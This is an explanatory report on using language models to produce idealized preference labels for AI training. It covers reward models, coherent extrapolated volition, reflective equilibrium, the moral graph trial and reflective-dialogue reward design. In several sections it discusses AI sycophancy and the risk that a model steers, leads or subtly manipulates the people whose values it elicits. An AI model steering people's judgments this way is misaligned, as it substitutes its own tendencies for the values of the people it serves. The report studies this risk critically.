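# AI-simulated deliberation as a source of idealized preference labels

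## Reflective preference labels and how a language model can supply them

Developers train AI assistants partly on human comparisons. A person, usually a paid annotator, reads a question and two replies that a language model wrote, and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. Developers collect many such labels and train the assistant to produce more replies like the ones people preferred. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

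An annotator working through a queue of comparisons has little time to think about each one. Several research groups have therefore proposed that a language model supply the missing reflection. Their goal is an idealized label, a preference label intended to record what the person would judge after adequate information and reflection. One way to get it is simulated deliberation, in which a language model writes out the reasons, objections or changes of mind that a person or group might have had. The obvious worry is steering, which is influence on a label from the model's own tendencies or wording rather than the person's values or reasons. Even a label that comes out the same every time could record a tendency of the model rather than what the person would conclude.

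### How a comparison becomes a score

Suppose an annotator, Nora, is choosing between two replies to Daniel, who has asked a friend whether he should quit his job and move home to look after his sick father. In reply A, the friend warmly tells Daniel that family comes first and that he won't regret going. In reply B, the friend suggests that he ask his employer for leave, and his sister for help, before he resigns. Nora has about a minute, and she picks A.

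The dataset keeps very little of this. A record holds a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, in the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some datasets also hold ratings or written critiques, but the plain pair leaves out Nora's reasons and how sure she was. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) reports that even when annotators rank several replies, developers often split the ranking into chosen and rejected pairs and do not train on the size of the difference.

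Developers then use the records to train a reward model. This is a neural network, often a language model with a single numerical output on top, that gives each reply a score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with people's choices. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains the assumption behind it: every item has a hidden strength, and a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If a reply with score *r* has strength *e*ʳ, the probability that a judge picks A over B is

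$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.69, so these scores imply that annotators would pick A in 69 comparisons out of 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. Nora chose A, so the penalty is 0.37. If she had chosen B, it would have been 1.17, and the scores would have moved further. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices across the whole dataset as probable as possible.

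The formula uses only the difference between scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. One check it recommends for a reward model is how well it predicts comparisons held out of training.

When a language model supplies the labels, the formula makes its consistency look like strength of preference in the reward model. If 69 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is 0.8 in A's favour. If a language model replaces them and answers B in 95 of 100 runs, the best-fitting gap is ln(95/5), about 2.9, in B's favour. The gap would be just as wide whether those 95 answers came from a habit of phrasing or from careful reasoning.

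It is also unclear whose preference the score expresses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The result depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, and Nora's own view can no longer be identified in it. *The History and Risks* lists as presumptions, not findings, that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values and that a reward model contains no preferences beyond those in the data developers collected. The second presumption becomes hard to maintain when a language model has helped produce the data.

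### Why a quick judgment may differ from a considered one

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that annotators judge under time pressure and may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that raters without expertise go by fluency, confidence and length. They also attribute sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with mistaken users, to people rewarding agreement more consistently than correction. Reply A has these attractions, since it sounds confident and agrees with what Daniel seems to want. Slides from the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* add that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing. For example, Nora might have chosen differently if reply B had come first on the screen.

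Nora's quick answer may still be right. The clearest cases in Kazeev and Phan's paper can be checked against an external outcome, such as whether a medical recommendation improves the patient's health. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should aim at competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's preferences only on the many tradeoffs that no external benchmark settles. Daniel's question mostly involves tradeoffs of that kind. With an hour to think, Nora might find out that employers in Daniel's line of work often grant leave, which would correct a mistake of fact. She might also remember nursing her own mother and decide, more firmly than before, that A is right. An idealized label has to allow for both outcomes.

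*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, arguing that preferences fail to capture the content of human values. It proposes aligning AI systems instead with standards that stakeholders negotiate for a particular social role, such as general-purpose assistant. More reflection does not answer this objection, because however long Nora thinks, her label still records only which reply she preferred.

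### Two accounts of idealized judgment

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should aim to do what people would want rather than what they ask for. It should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we would like to be and had grown up further together, and only where those extrapolated wishes agree.

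The proposal concerns all of humanity, but it builds on the case of a single person. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives a more everyday example, in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the helper brings lemonade. It lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control.

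Yudkowsky classifies extrapolations by distance. An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium if agreement would take extended education and argument, and long if the person's present self would find the result incomprehensible. He thought that people who help other people should keep to short extrapolations. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not mean this rule for superintelligent machines, which he thought called for different precautions, but it fits annotation fairly well. A developer can show Nora the idealized label with the argument for it and see whether she agrees.

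Yudkowsky also warned that calling a process an extrapolation does not make it one. Someone could use that name for a process that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. Yudkowsky's imagined machine would work from a complete readout of Fred's brain state, or at least an approximate model of his mind, while a language model given three sentences about Nora has far less to work from. He also wanted the machine to leave the problem pending instead of guessing when a person's extrapolated wishes turn out to be chaotic, but a chosen-and-rejected pair cannot record that outcome.

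The philosopher John Rawls offered a method that a person can carry out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out its steps. The person starts from considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that she drops judgments that are unstable over time or in which she has little confidence. She then looks for principles that account for the remaining judgments, and where the two conflict, she revises one or the other. Nora might try the principle that a friend should support a decision the other person has already half made. If she would still warn a friend who has half decided to take a ruinous loan, she has to narrow the principle or give up the warning. In the wide version of the method, she also considers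 rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree.

Two parts of this account matter for simulation. First, principles and theories affect the equilibrium only through the deliberator's own judgments, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have no effect if she is not persuaded. When a language model writes both the argument and the reaction to it, there is no deliberator to persuade. Second, the end point may not be unique. Rawls accepted that a person's initial judgments and the course of her reflection can affect the principles she settles on. Reflection also doesn't reliably remove the effects of how a question is presented. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), cited in the encyclopedia, order and framing affected the judgments of professional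 philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that Rawls's method resembles the way developers already train language models, since both filter out unreliable judgments and then revise in rounds. He wants developers to let the guiding principles change too. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt a premise they associate with Yudkowsky, that there is an objective behind people's disagreements that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies function despite disagreements that no argument will remove. This is a reason to doubt a single idealized label for everybody, but not an idealized label for Nora, which requires only that she would reach some conclusion of her own.

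### Four properties of a label

Suppose a developer wants such a label for Nora, and a procedure that uses a language model returns B, but Nora would conclude A if she had a week and accurate facts. She thinks that people in Daniel's position have usually made up their minds and need someone on their side. The language model's default stance, meaning the answer it tends to give without information about the person, is to recommend practical inquiries first in this case. Label B can still pass several tests.

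Repeat stability means that the procedure gives the same label each time it is run. The developer runs it twenty times and gets B every time. This is unsurprising given the default stance, and the result would have been the same with anyone's details in the prompt, or with none.

Persistence means that a person's changed judgment is still there after a stated time. Here the developer shows the real Nora a page of considerations that the model has written. She switches to B, and two weeks later she still says B. But the model had invented one of the claims on the page, that people who resign to care for a parent almost never find comparable work again. Nora's judgment persists because she still believes this false claim, though she has forgotten where she read it.

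Stability under further reflection is more demanding, because the label must survive new arguments, including good ones against it. The developer has the language model write objections to B and then answer them in Nora's voice, and after each exchange the simulated Nora returns to B. But the same tendencies shape both the objections and the answers. The consideration that would move the real Nora, what she learned while nursing her mother, either never comes up or gets less weight than she would give it. Objections from another source would make the test harder to pass, but a label can still survive many good arguments if nobody raises the one that matters to this person.

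Fidelity to the person means that the simulated label matches what that particular person concludes after really reflecting. In this example, B lacks it. A developer can check fidelity directly by having Nora reflect and comparing her answer with the simulated one, taking care that the model has not shaped her reflection too. This requires the effort that simulating her was meant to save, but a developer can still do it for a sample of people. Statistical tests, such as replacing one person's details with another's, can also help separate the person's influence on the label from the model's.

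A procedure can also have high fidelity but low repeat stability. If Rawls was right that the course of reflection can affect where a person ends up, Nora might conclude A on six occasions out of ten and B on the other four. A procedure whose answers varied in about that proportion would then describe her more accurately than one that always returned A. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". A developer who tunes a procedure until it always gives the same answer may be removing real variation in the person's conclusions.

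### Where the model enters

A language model can write the material that a person judges. It might write a story in which Daniel follows reply A, or a forecast of his finances a year after he resigns, and Nora then decides which reply was better. She reaches the verdict for her own reasons, but the model can steer her through what the story includes, how vividly it tells each part, and whether its facts are true. Nora can reject a story she finds implausible, but she cannot weigh a consequence that the model left out.

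The model can instead lead the person's reflection. It asks Nora why she chose A, puts an objection to her, asks whether she would say the same about a stranger, and at some point stops. Nora supplies every answer, but the model chooses the questions and their order, and the findings on order effects give some reason to think that this choice can influence the result. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from what it calls technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. A dialogue could drift from guidance toward imposition even if Nora would not object to any single question.

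The model can also replace the person. It receives a description of Nora, or of a group, or only a general instruction to consider people's long-term interests, and it writes both the deliberation and the verdict. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its own outputs against written principles, also fits this category, since the model does work that an annotator would otherwise do. Repeating the process takes little effort, so evidence of repeat stability is easy to collect. But this is also where the default stance can influence the verdict most, because no person is present to disagree.

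Three questions therefore apply to any method of this kind. The first is what the person contributes, which may be a verdict, reasons, answers to questions, a few lines of biography, or nothing. The second is what the model contributes, and whether that alone could have produced the label. The third is what kind of stability the researchers showed. They may have shown that the procedure gave the same result when rerun, that people still held the judgment after a stated time, that the judgment survived good arguments against it, or that it matched what those same people concluded for themselves.

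## The moral graph: people judge which value is wiser in stories a model wrote

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for collecting and ranking people's values on difficult questions, so that developers can train a language model on the result. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, first ran it in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe it in full in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

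A chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, first interviews a participant and writes a card describing what she cares about. She then reads short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone gives up one value for another, and votes on whether that person became wiser. Participants' votes link the values into a network called the moral graph, and an algorithm picks out the wisest values.

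Each link in the moral graph resembles a preference label, except that it compares two values instead of two replies. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine does the extrapolating. They would ask people which values are wiser and keep the answers where anyone can inspect them. People make these judgments, but a model has worded, selected and arranged the material they judge.

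### From an interview to a values card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Intimacy counts as a value because she cherishes it, whereas the opening hours are only a practical matter.

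The chatbot identifies these criteria by asking what the participant pays attention to when she chooses. Each answer is called an attentional policy. A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of her attentional policies, leaving out the instrumental ones. The card is more specific than a word like "honesty". Two people who value honesty would get different cards if one attends to gaps in her evidence and the other to how a listener might misunderstand her.

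In the trial, each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive questions a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If she offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about an episode from her own life or somebody she admires. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants finished with a card.

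A transcript in the paper's appendix illustrates how much the model contributes. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder because the baby feels pain and has a soul. When questioned, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and had thought mainly of herself, and that she had since matured in her faith. GPT-4 wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users keep to their religious beliefs. The card mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words she had not used, but does not mention the unborn child, her original reason.

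She replied "Yes exactly", but limited this to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. That answer is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose of building one shared graph for training a model. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the transcript ends without a revised card. Her acceptance is some evidence that the card describes her value, but people sometimes defend choices they did not make, and the card leaves out her condition.

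The words a participant approves may also come from the model's interview with somebody else. Before she sees her new card, the software searches the existing cards for one with nearly the same content. If GPT-4 classifies the two as expressing the same value, she sees the existing card instead and rates how well it represents her. The graph needs this step because people can only share a value if they share a card. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

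The Meaning Alignment Institute had anticipated this kind of problem. Its August 2023 design post, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, warned under the heading "Leading the Witness" that the chatbot might lead people to cards that don't represent their true positions, or even plant values that suit whoever runs the system.

### What "wiser" means, and one edge in full

The paper defines "wiser" for one person and one context at a time. A person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in a context if, once she has learned to choose by *a*, she no longer needs to choose by *b* there. This can happen because *a* clarifies what was really important about *b*, or because *a* balances *b* against other things that matter. The paper distinguishes such gains from a "shift in focus", in which someone simply starts to care about something else.

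Judging which of two values is wiser proved too difficult for participants in the abstract, so the researchers added stories. They first use a prompt to group values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of values, GPT-4 then writes down what both are really about, what the change from the old value to the new one clarified about the old one, and how the old value's attentional policies carry over to the new one. It then composes a story from these notes.

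One example pair in the appendix comes from the parenting question, in the context "When motivation is an issue". The old value is "Inspiring Discipline", whose card lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. The new value is "Igniting Curiosity", whose card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards their passions. According to GPT-4's output, both values are really about achievement and personal growth, and curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone.

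In the finished story, the narrator used to believe in discipline and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to more enjoyable and lasting growth. Participants saw the story beside the two cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser. Most said yes, and the graph gained an edge from discipline to curiosity.

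In the story, discipline was making the narrator miserable and curiosity worked, so a reader who accepts that has little reason to vote no. But the story is about a person with a hobby, while the question was about a boy who won't do his homework. A participant could think that this narrator grew wiser and also that a 10-year-old needs some discipline. The definition also requires more than the notes establish. If curiosity is only more powerful than discipline *alone*, the parent may still need both.

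Klingefjord and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They say that writing the stories to imply the right kind of gain makes voters more likely to mean "wiser" as the paper defines it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Someone who votes yes might instead mean that the narrator seems happier, or that they themselves like the new value better.

### From votes to a ranking

Each participant judged three stories, which the software chose for having values close in meaning to the participant's own card. The paper lists the possible answers as yes, no and not sure. The October 2023 trial report, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, lists four: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure.

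In the paper's description, a majority is enough to create an edge, but the trial report adds two filters. The researchers threw out an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. If eight voters in ten see an increase, one sees a parallel concern and one is unsure, the entropy is about 0.9 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even four-way split. Of the 71 candidate edges with enough votes, the researchers eliminated only 2 because voters disagreed about direction.

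Five hundred people judged three stories each, which gives at most 1,500 votes. The finished graph had 100 edges, so each edge received 15 votes or fewer on average. The voters on each edge were not a cross-section of the country, because people mostly judged values similar to their own.

To find the winners, Klingefjord and colleagues apply PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. In its standard form, the score of a value *v* is

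$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

where *N* is the number of values, the sum runs over every value *u* with an edge to *v*, *L*(*u*) is the number of edges leaving *u*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose that some voters find A wiser than B and others find D wiser than A. In a plain count, A and D have one edge each in their favour. PageRank passes A's score on to D, and after rescaling the scores to add up to 1, B has 0.18, A has 0.34 and D has 0.47.

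The institute's design post defends this with an example. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, it seems reasonable to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value too, because Alice has said that Betty is wise about this. The authors admit that this assumes some transitivity in moral judgments. They think their data support the assumption for one step and want more research on longer chains.

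PageRank also spreads the effect of any steering in the stories. If a persuasive story wins votes for the edge from B to A, D gains weight too. A value that no story ends in always gets the minimum score, (1 − *d*)/*N*, however wise people would have judged it. GPT-4 therefore has some influence over which values can win, because its prompts determine which pairs get a story and in which direction the story runs.

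### Why the authors trust the result

Klingefjord and colleagues have a substantial case for treating the graph as the participants' work. They expect the attentional policies collected in the interview to be harder to fake or pick up from a campaign, because someone who repeats a slogan can't easily describe what she attends to when she lives by it. Participants can correct a card until they are satisfied, and they can reject any story. If they disagree about which of two values is wiser, the graph leaves out the edge between them.

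The researchers also see the stories as a strength. In deliberative democracy, citizens hear one another's reasons before they vote, and a story gives participants a reason in about a minute. In the follow-up survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants. According to the trial report, Republicans and Democrats who had chosen different values often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. Anyone can also trace a winning value back through the votes to the interviews it came from, which is nearly impossible with an ordinary reward model.

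In a majority vote, what only a few people know from experience tends to get lost, and the researchers hoped that the moral graph would capture it. They used a prompt to search the abortion interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and found 60 such conversations, covering 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers added edges from more participants, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking, even though the algorithm had no information about who had this experience, while it slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

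We would hope to see this if people recognise good advice from those who have lived through a situation, but it is only one value in one scenario. A model trained to respect users' choices might well favour a card called "Informed Autonomy" even without these women's input, and write convincing stories around it. To check, the researchers could fairly easily have GPT-4 vote on the same cards and see whether the value still rises. If it did, we would learn little from the ranking about what the participants had added.

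### What the trial's figures can show

The institute recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online panel, to match the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values after merging.

After the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. This is decent evidence that participants, including those who started with a slogan, didn't feel the chatbot was putting words in their mouths. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to rate how ideological each opening message was, and found no correlation between that rating and how well participants thought their values expressed what they cared about. But participants could feel well represented even if another interviewer would have arrived at a different card. The paper also reports no later survey, so we can't tell whether the feeling lasted.

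According to the abstract, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not win. The question described in the main text was narrower. Participants saw their own value alongside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether theirs had ended up in a fair position. They were not asked about the other 82 values. An appendix gives the same 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, because it would mean that people gave up their first answer, but the main text's description of the question doesn't support it.

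For comparison, the authors ran two deliberations of 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's comments. Anthropic had used it for Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public help write the principles for a model. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. Participants evidently preferred it, though this may be because a chatbot gave them 15 minutes of individual attention.

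Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants some cards from the question they had chosen and some from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. People picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. The authors conclude that the values generalise to new situations. The result could equally mean that GPT-4 writes cards so broadly agreeable that they suit almost any question, which would fit poorly with the claim that the cards are fine-grained.

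The graph contained one small cycle, a loop in which A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. The institute had predicted in its design post that cycles would appear if groups voted to protect their own interests, because each side's answers would point a different way. The near absence of cycles is therefore some evidence against factional voting. However, the researchers had already removed contested edges, and according to the trial report they also left out edges that would create loops. A graph with 100 edges among 85 values also has limited room for loops. Even if the directions were random, three values joined in a triangle would form a cycle only one time in four, and four values joined in a ring only one time in eight.

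More importantly, persuasive stories would produce the same result. Suppose GPT-4 always describes a move from discipline to curiosity, never the reverse, and does the same for every other pair of values. If most readers accept the stories, their votes will agree and the graph will have no cycles, but it will only record GPT-4's own ranking.

### Running the story backwards

Having GPT-4 write a second story for every pair of values could separate these explanations. The second story would use the same steps and be about the same length, but the narrator would move in the opposite direction. Participants would see one of the two versions at random and answer the same question.

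The story for the worked edge is easy to reverse. In the reversed version, the narrator used to follow curiosity wherever it led. She bought a telescope, read about it for a week and lost interest when the mathematics got difficult, as she had with the piano and with Italian. A friend who went out to observe on every clear night could by then find faint galaxies without a chart. The narrator realized that she had wanted to get good at something through her enthusiasms, and that a routine would get her there. This story meets the paper's requirements as well as the original does, because it has the same shared good, achievement and growth, and makes clear what the old value lacked.

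Suppose that 80% of readers say the original narrator became wiser. If only 20% say the same of the narrator in the reversed story, readers are rejecting a story that contradicts their judgment, and the graph should keep the edge. If 75% do, most of the original 80% came from the way the story was told. Readers could approve of both stories without being gullible, because a rigid person may really grow wiser by discovering curiosity, and a scattered one by discovering discipline. But in that case neither value makes the other unnecessary, and the graph should have no edge between them in this context.

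Klingefjord and colleagues report no such comparison. The trial report calls the two edges that the researchers dropped over direction "bidirectional", which may mean that stories happened to run both ways or that some voters chose "a decrease", but it gives no paired results. The option to vote "a decrease" is useful, but it doesn't replace the control, because a voter who uses it has to disagree with the only story she sees.

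The authors recognise the gap. They list model bias among the paper's limitations and say that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real changes of mind from participants' own chats, which would at least rule out invented events. In the trial report, the institute also considers a future superintelligent system that adds edges for people to check. It says this would be safe only if moral reasoning is "hard to counterfeit", so that the system can't produce good-sounding arguments for arbitrary transitions. The reversed story tests for this, and that test could have been run on GPT-4 in 2023.

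The control would not catch bias from the wording of the cards, which the model also wrote and which stays the same in both versions. The curiosity card describes a user's eyes lighting up, while the discipline card offers "strategies". If participants choose the livelier card whichever way the story runs, the control will show a consistent preference for curiosity, although they may instead prefer GPT-4's prose. Having participants write both cards in their own words would help to rule this out.

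### Since 2024

The trial took place in 2023, and the paper left training a model for later but outlined two ways to do it. For each prompt, a developer could look up the highest-ranking value for the context and have annotators or a language model rate replies by how well they follow it. Alternatively, the developer could generate a reply for each value and use the order in the graph to mark the preferred one, which would turn the graph's edges directly into idealized labels. The authors said they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph.

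The project changed over time. On the grant page for *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an openly available model trained on synthetic data, a dataset, a paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. The closing note, which gives no results, says that other sources had covered the funding. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute likewise describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for fine-tuning an open model.

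In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its developers used a chain of prompts to reason about a user's situation, identify what deserved attention in it, and write a reply based on that. They then trained the model on these conversations and taught it to mark which value inspired each passage. The model card describes the data as synthetic, doesn't mention the 500 Americans or any votes, and cites no accompanying paper. It also warns that the model's understanding of values may not match real-world ethical considerations. WiseLLama therefore shows that a developer can train a model to reason in terms of attentional policies, but it doesn't test the graph that people voted on.

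The Meaning Alignment Institute has since turned to broader questions. The 2025 posts in its archive include a plan for AI "market intermediaries" that would bargain on consumers' behalf, and a call for testers for a social app. In July 2025, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced the institute's research programme on aligning institutions together with AI systems. Its *Model Integrity and Character*, from February 2026, compares attentional policies with the detailed description of honesty in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. It reports no new trial of the moral graph, and says that how to verify a model's integrity is still an open question.

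*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the research programme's main paper, presents the moral graph as an early example of a structured model of values and cites the 2023 trial as evidence. It reports that 89% of participants agreed that both the process and the output were fair, which is looser than the trial's question about three cards. Edelman and colleagues also criticize methods that record values as free text. When a specification comes out of a long dialogue with an AI system, they write, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted, and a satisfied user may have been understood or subtly manipulated. They think structured cards resist this better. But the "Religious Adherence" card also came out of a long dialogue, and the 89.1% figure measures satisfaction. One of their open research questions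 is how to tell whether an AI system that helps someone think about values is giving real moral assistance or manipulating her.

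## Reflective dialogue: the person decides while a model asks the questions

In the moral graph trial, participants could only vote on stories that GPT-4 had already written. In a reflective dialogue, the person states her view first and a language model responds. The model guesses at the reasons behind her judgments, suggests others, and asks what she thinks of them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses such dialogues to build a separate reward model for each person, in a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA).

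The person supplies every verdict in IRDA and can reject any suggestion, but the model chooses what to suggest. Experiments on annotation and persuasion from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much such choices can influence her verdicts.

### From a few explained examples to a reward model

Blair and colleagues tested IRDA on agents in small simulated worlds and left testing it on chatbot replies for future work. In their first study, the world is a grid of 36 squares divided into four orchards, one owned by a blue agent and the others by three grey agents. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for picking up garbage. The participant has to decide whether the blue agent behaves "respectfully", and it is up to her what that means.

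The software has a large pool of trajectories, which are recordings of the agent's moves, but can show the participant only a few. It turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and groups them with *k*-means clustering, a standard algorithm that forms groups whose members lie close to the group's average. It then shows her the trajectory nearest each group's average, so that she sees clearly different kinds of behaviour. For each one, she writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acted respectfully and why.

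A language model then receives her explanations with a text drawing of each trajectory, and writes a hypothesis about the features she is using and a list of others she could use. The researchers' earlier and longer paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives a simplified example. The hypothesis is that a key factor seems to be whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and the other features are whether it helps pick up garbage and whether it steals apples. The participant replies to both the hypothesis and the list. If her definition has changed, she can go back and explain the first examples again.

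The next stage looks for cases that the model can't yet call. The model receives the whole conversation and a new trajectory *τ*, and the software reads off the probability *p*₁ that it would answer "respectful" and the probability *p*₀ that it would answer "disrespectful". The uncertainty is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p_1(\tau) - p_0(\tau)|$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The software shows the participant the trajectory with the highest uncertainty and adds her explanation to the conversation. In the full design, this repeats until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. To save time in the studies, each participant went through this stage once and could revise her first explanations once.

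No training takes place. The reward model is a language model with this person's conversation in its prompt, and it gives a new trajectory a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable answer and 0 if not. Unlike an ordinary reward model's scores, the prompt preserves her reasons in her own words, where anyone can read them. The reward is also coarser, because it can't rank two options that both get a 1.

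Suppose Nora, who picked the warm reply to Daniel, went through the same procedure. The model might tell her that she seems to favour replies that support a decision the other person has already made. It might then suggest that she also consider whether a reply mentions Daniel's savings. She could accept that suggestion or dismiss it as irrelevant, and her answer would go into the prompt either way.

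### Why the person should be there

Blair and colleagues base the method on psychological research on preference construction, according to which people in unfamiliar situations often have no ready preference to report. They have general values, and they work out something more concrete when somebody asks. For example, hardly anyone has a prior opinion on whether an agent should clear a neighbour's garbage before picking its own apples. The researchers also cite consumer research in which people who reflected on tradeoffs stated more stable preferences.

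If this is right, it counts against simulating the reflection without the person. If Nora has not yet worked out what she thinks about Daniel, no description of her contains the answer, and a model can only guess where her thinking would go. Rawls's method also requires a deliberator who can refuse to be persuaded. At least one participant in the orchard study did refuse, keeping the original definition after hearing the model's alternatives.

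But if a preference takes shape during the conversation, whoever asks the questions helps to shape it. Blair and colleagues write that the system's suggestions "actively shaped participants' respect definitions", and they count this as a benefit of reflection.

### What the two studies found

The researchers recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for the orchard study. Another 9 took part in a study based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, with different victims depending on the choice. The dialogues averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios without help. The researchers tested the reward models on 20 of these and used the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison.

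The most important comparison was with a language model that had each participant's written explanations but not the reflective dialogue. The study had no separate group of people who skipped the dialogue.

In the orchard study, IRDA had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for the baseline. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The 95% interval for the difference was 5 to 13 points. In the dilemma study, plain accuracy was 65% compared with 53%, with an interval of 4 to 27 points and a *p*-value of .05. This second result is weak evidence because the study had nine participants.

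The comparison with neural networks shows that a personal dialogue is more useful when people disagree. In the orchard study, a network trained on one person's 30 labels reached 59%, and a network trained on everyone's 630 labels reached 48%, no better than guessing. Participants disagreed about respect. Their explanations used 12 different features, and only one pair of participants used the same set. IRDA did better than both networks with four explained examples per person. On the dilemmas, where people agreed more, the simplest networks reached 77% to 79%, well above IRDA's 65%, although the networks needed 30 labels from each person and IRDA used six examples.

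An accuracy of 68% still leaves many errors. Some may be due to participants who would have answered differently on another day, which only a retest could show. Others may be due to the model. The 2024 paper names GPT-4 Turbo as the source of the suggestions and the 2025 paper names GPT-3.5. Today's models would probably predict people's answers better than either, and they might also make more persuasive suggestions.

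### The test labels came after the suggestions

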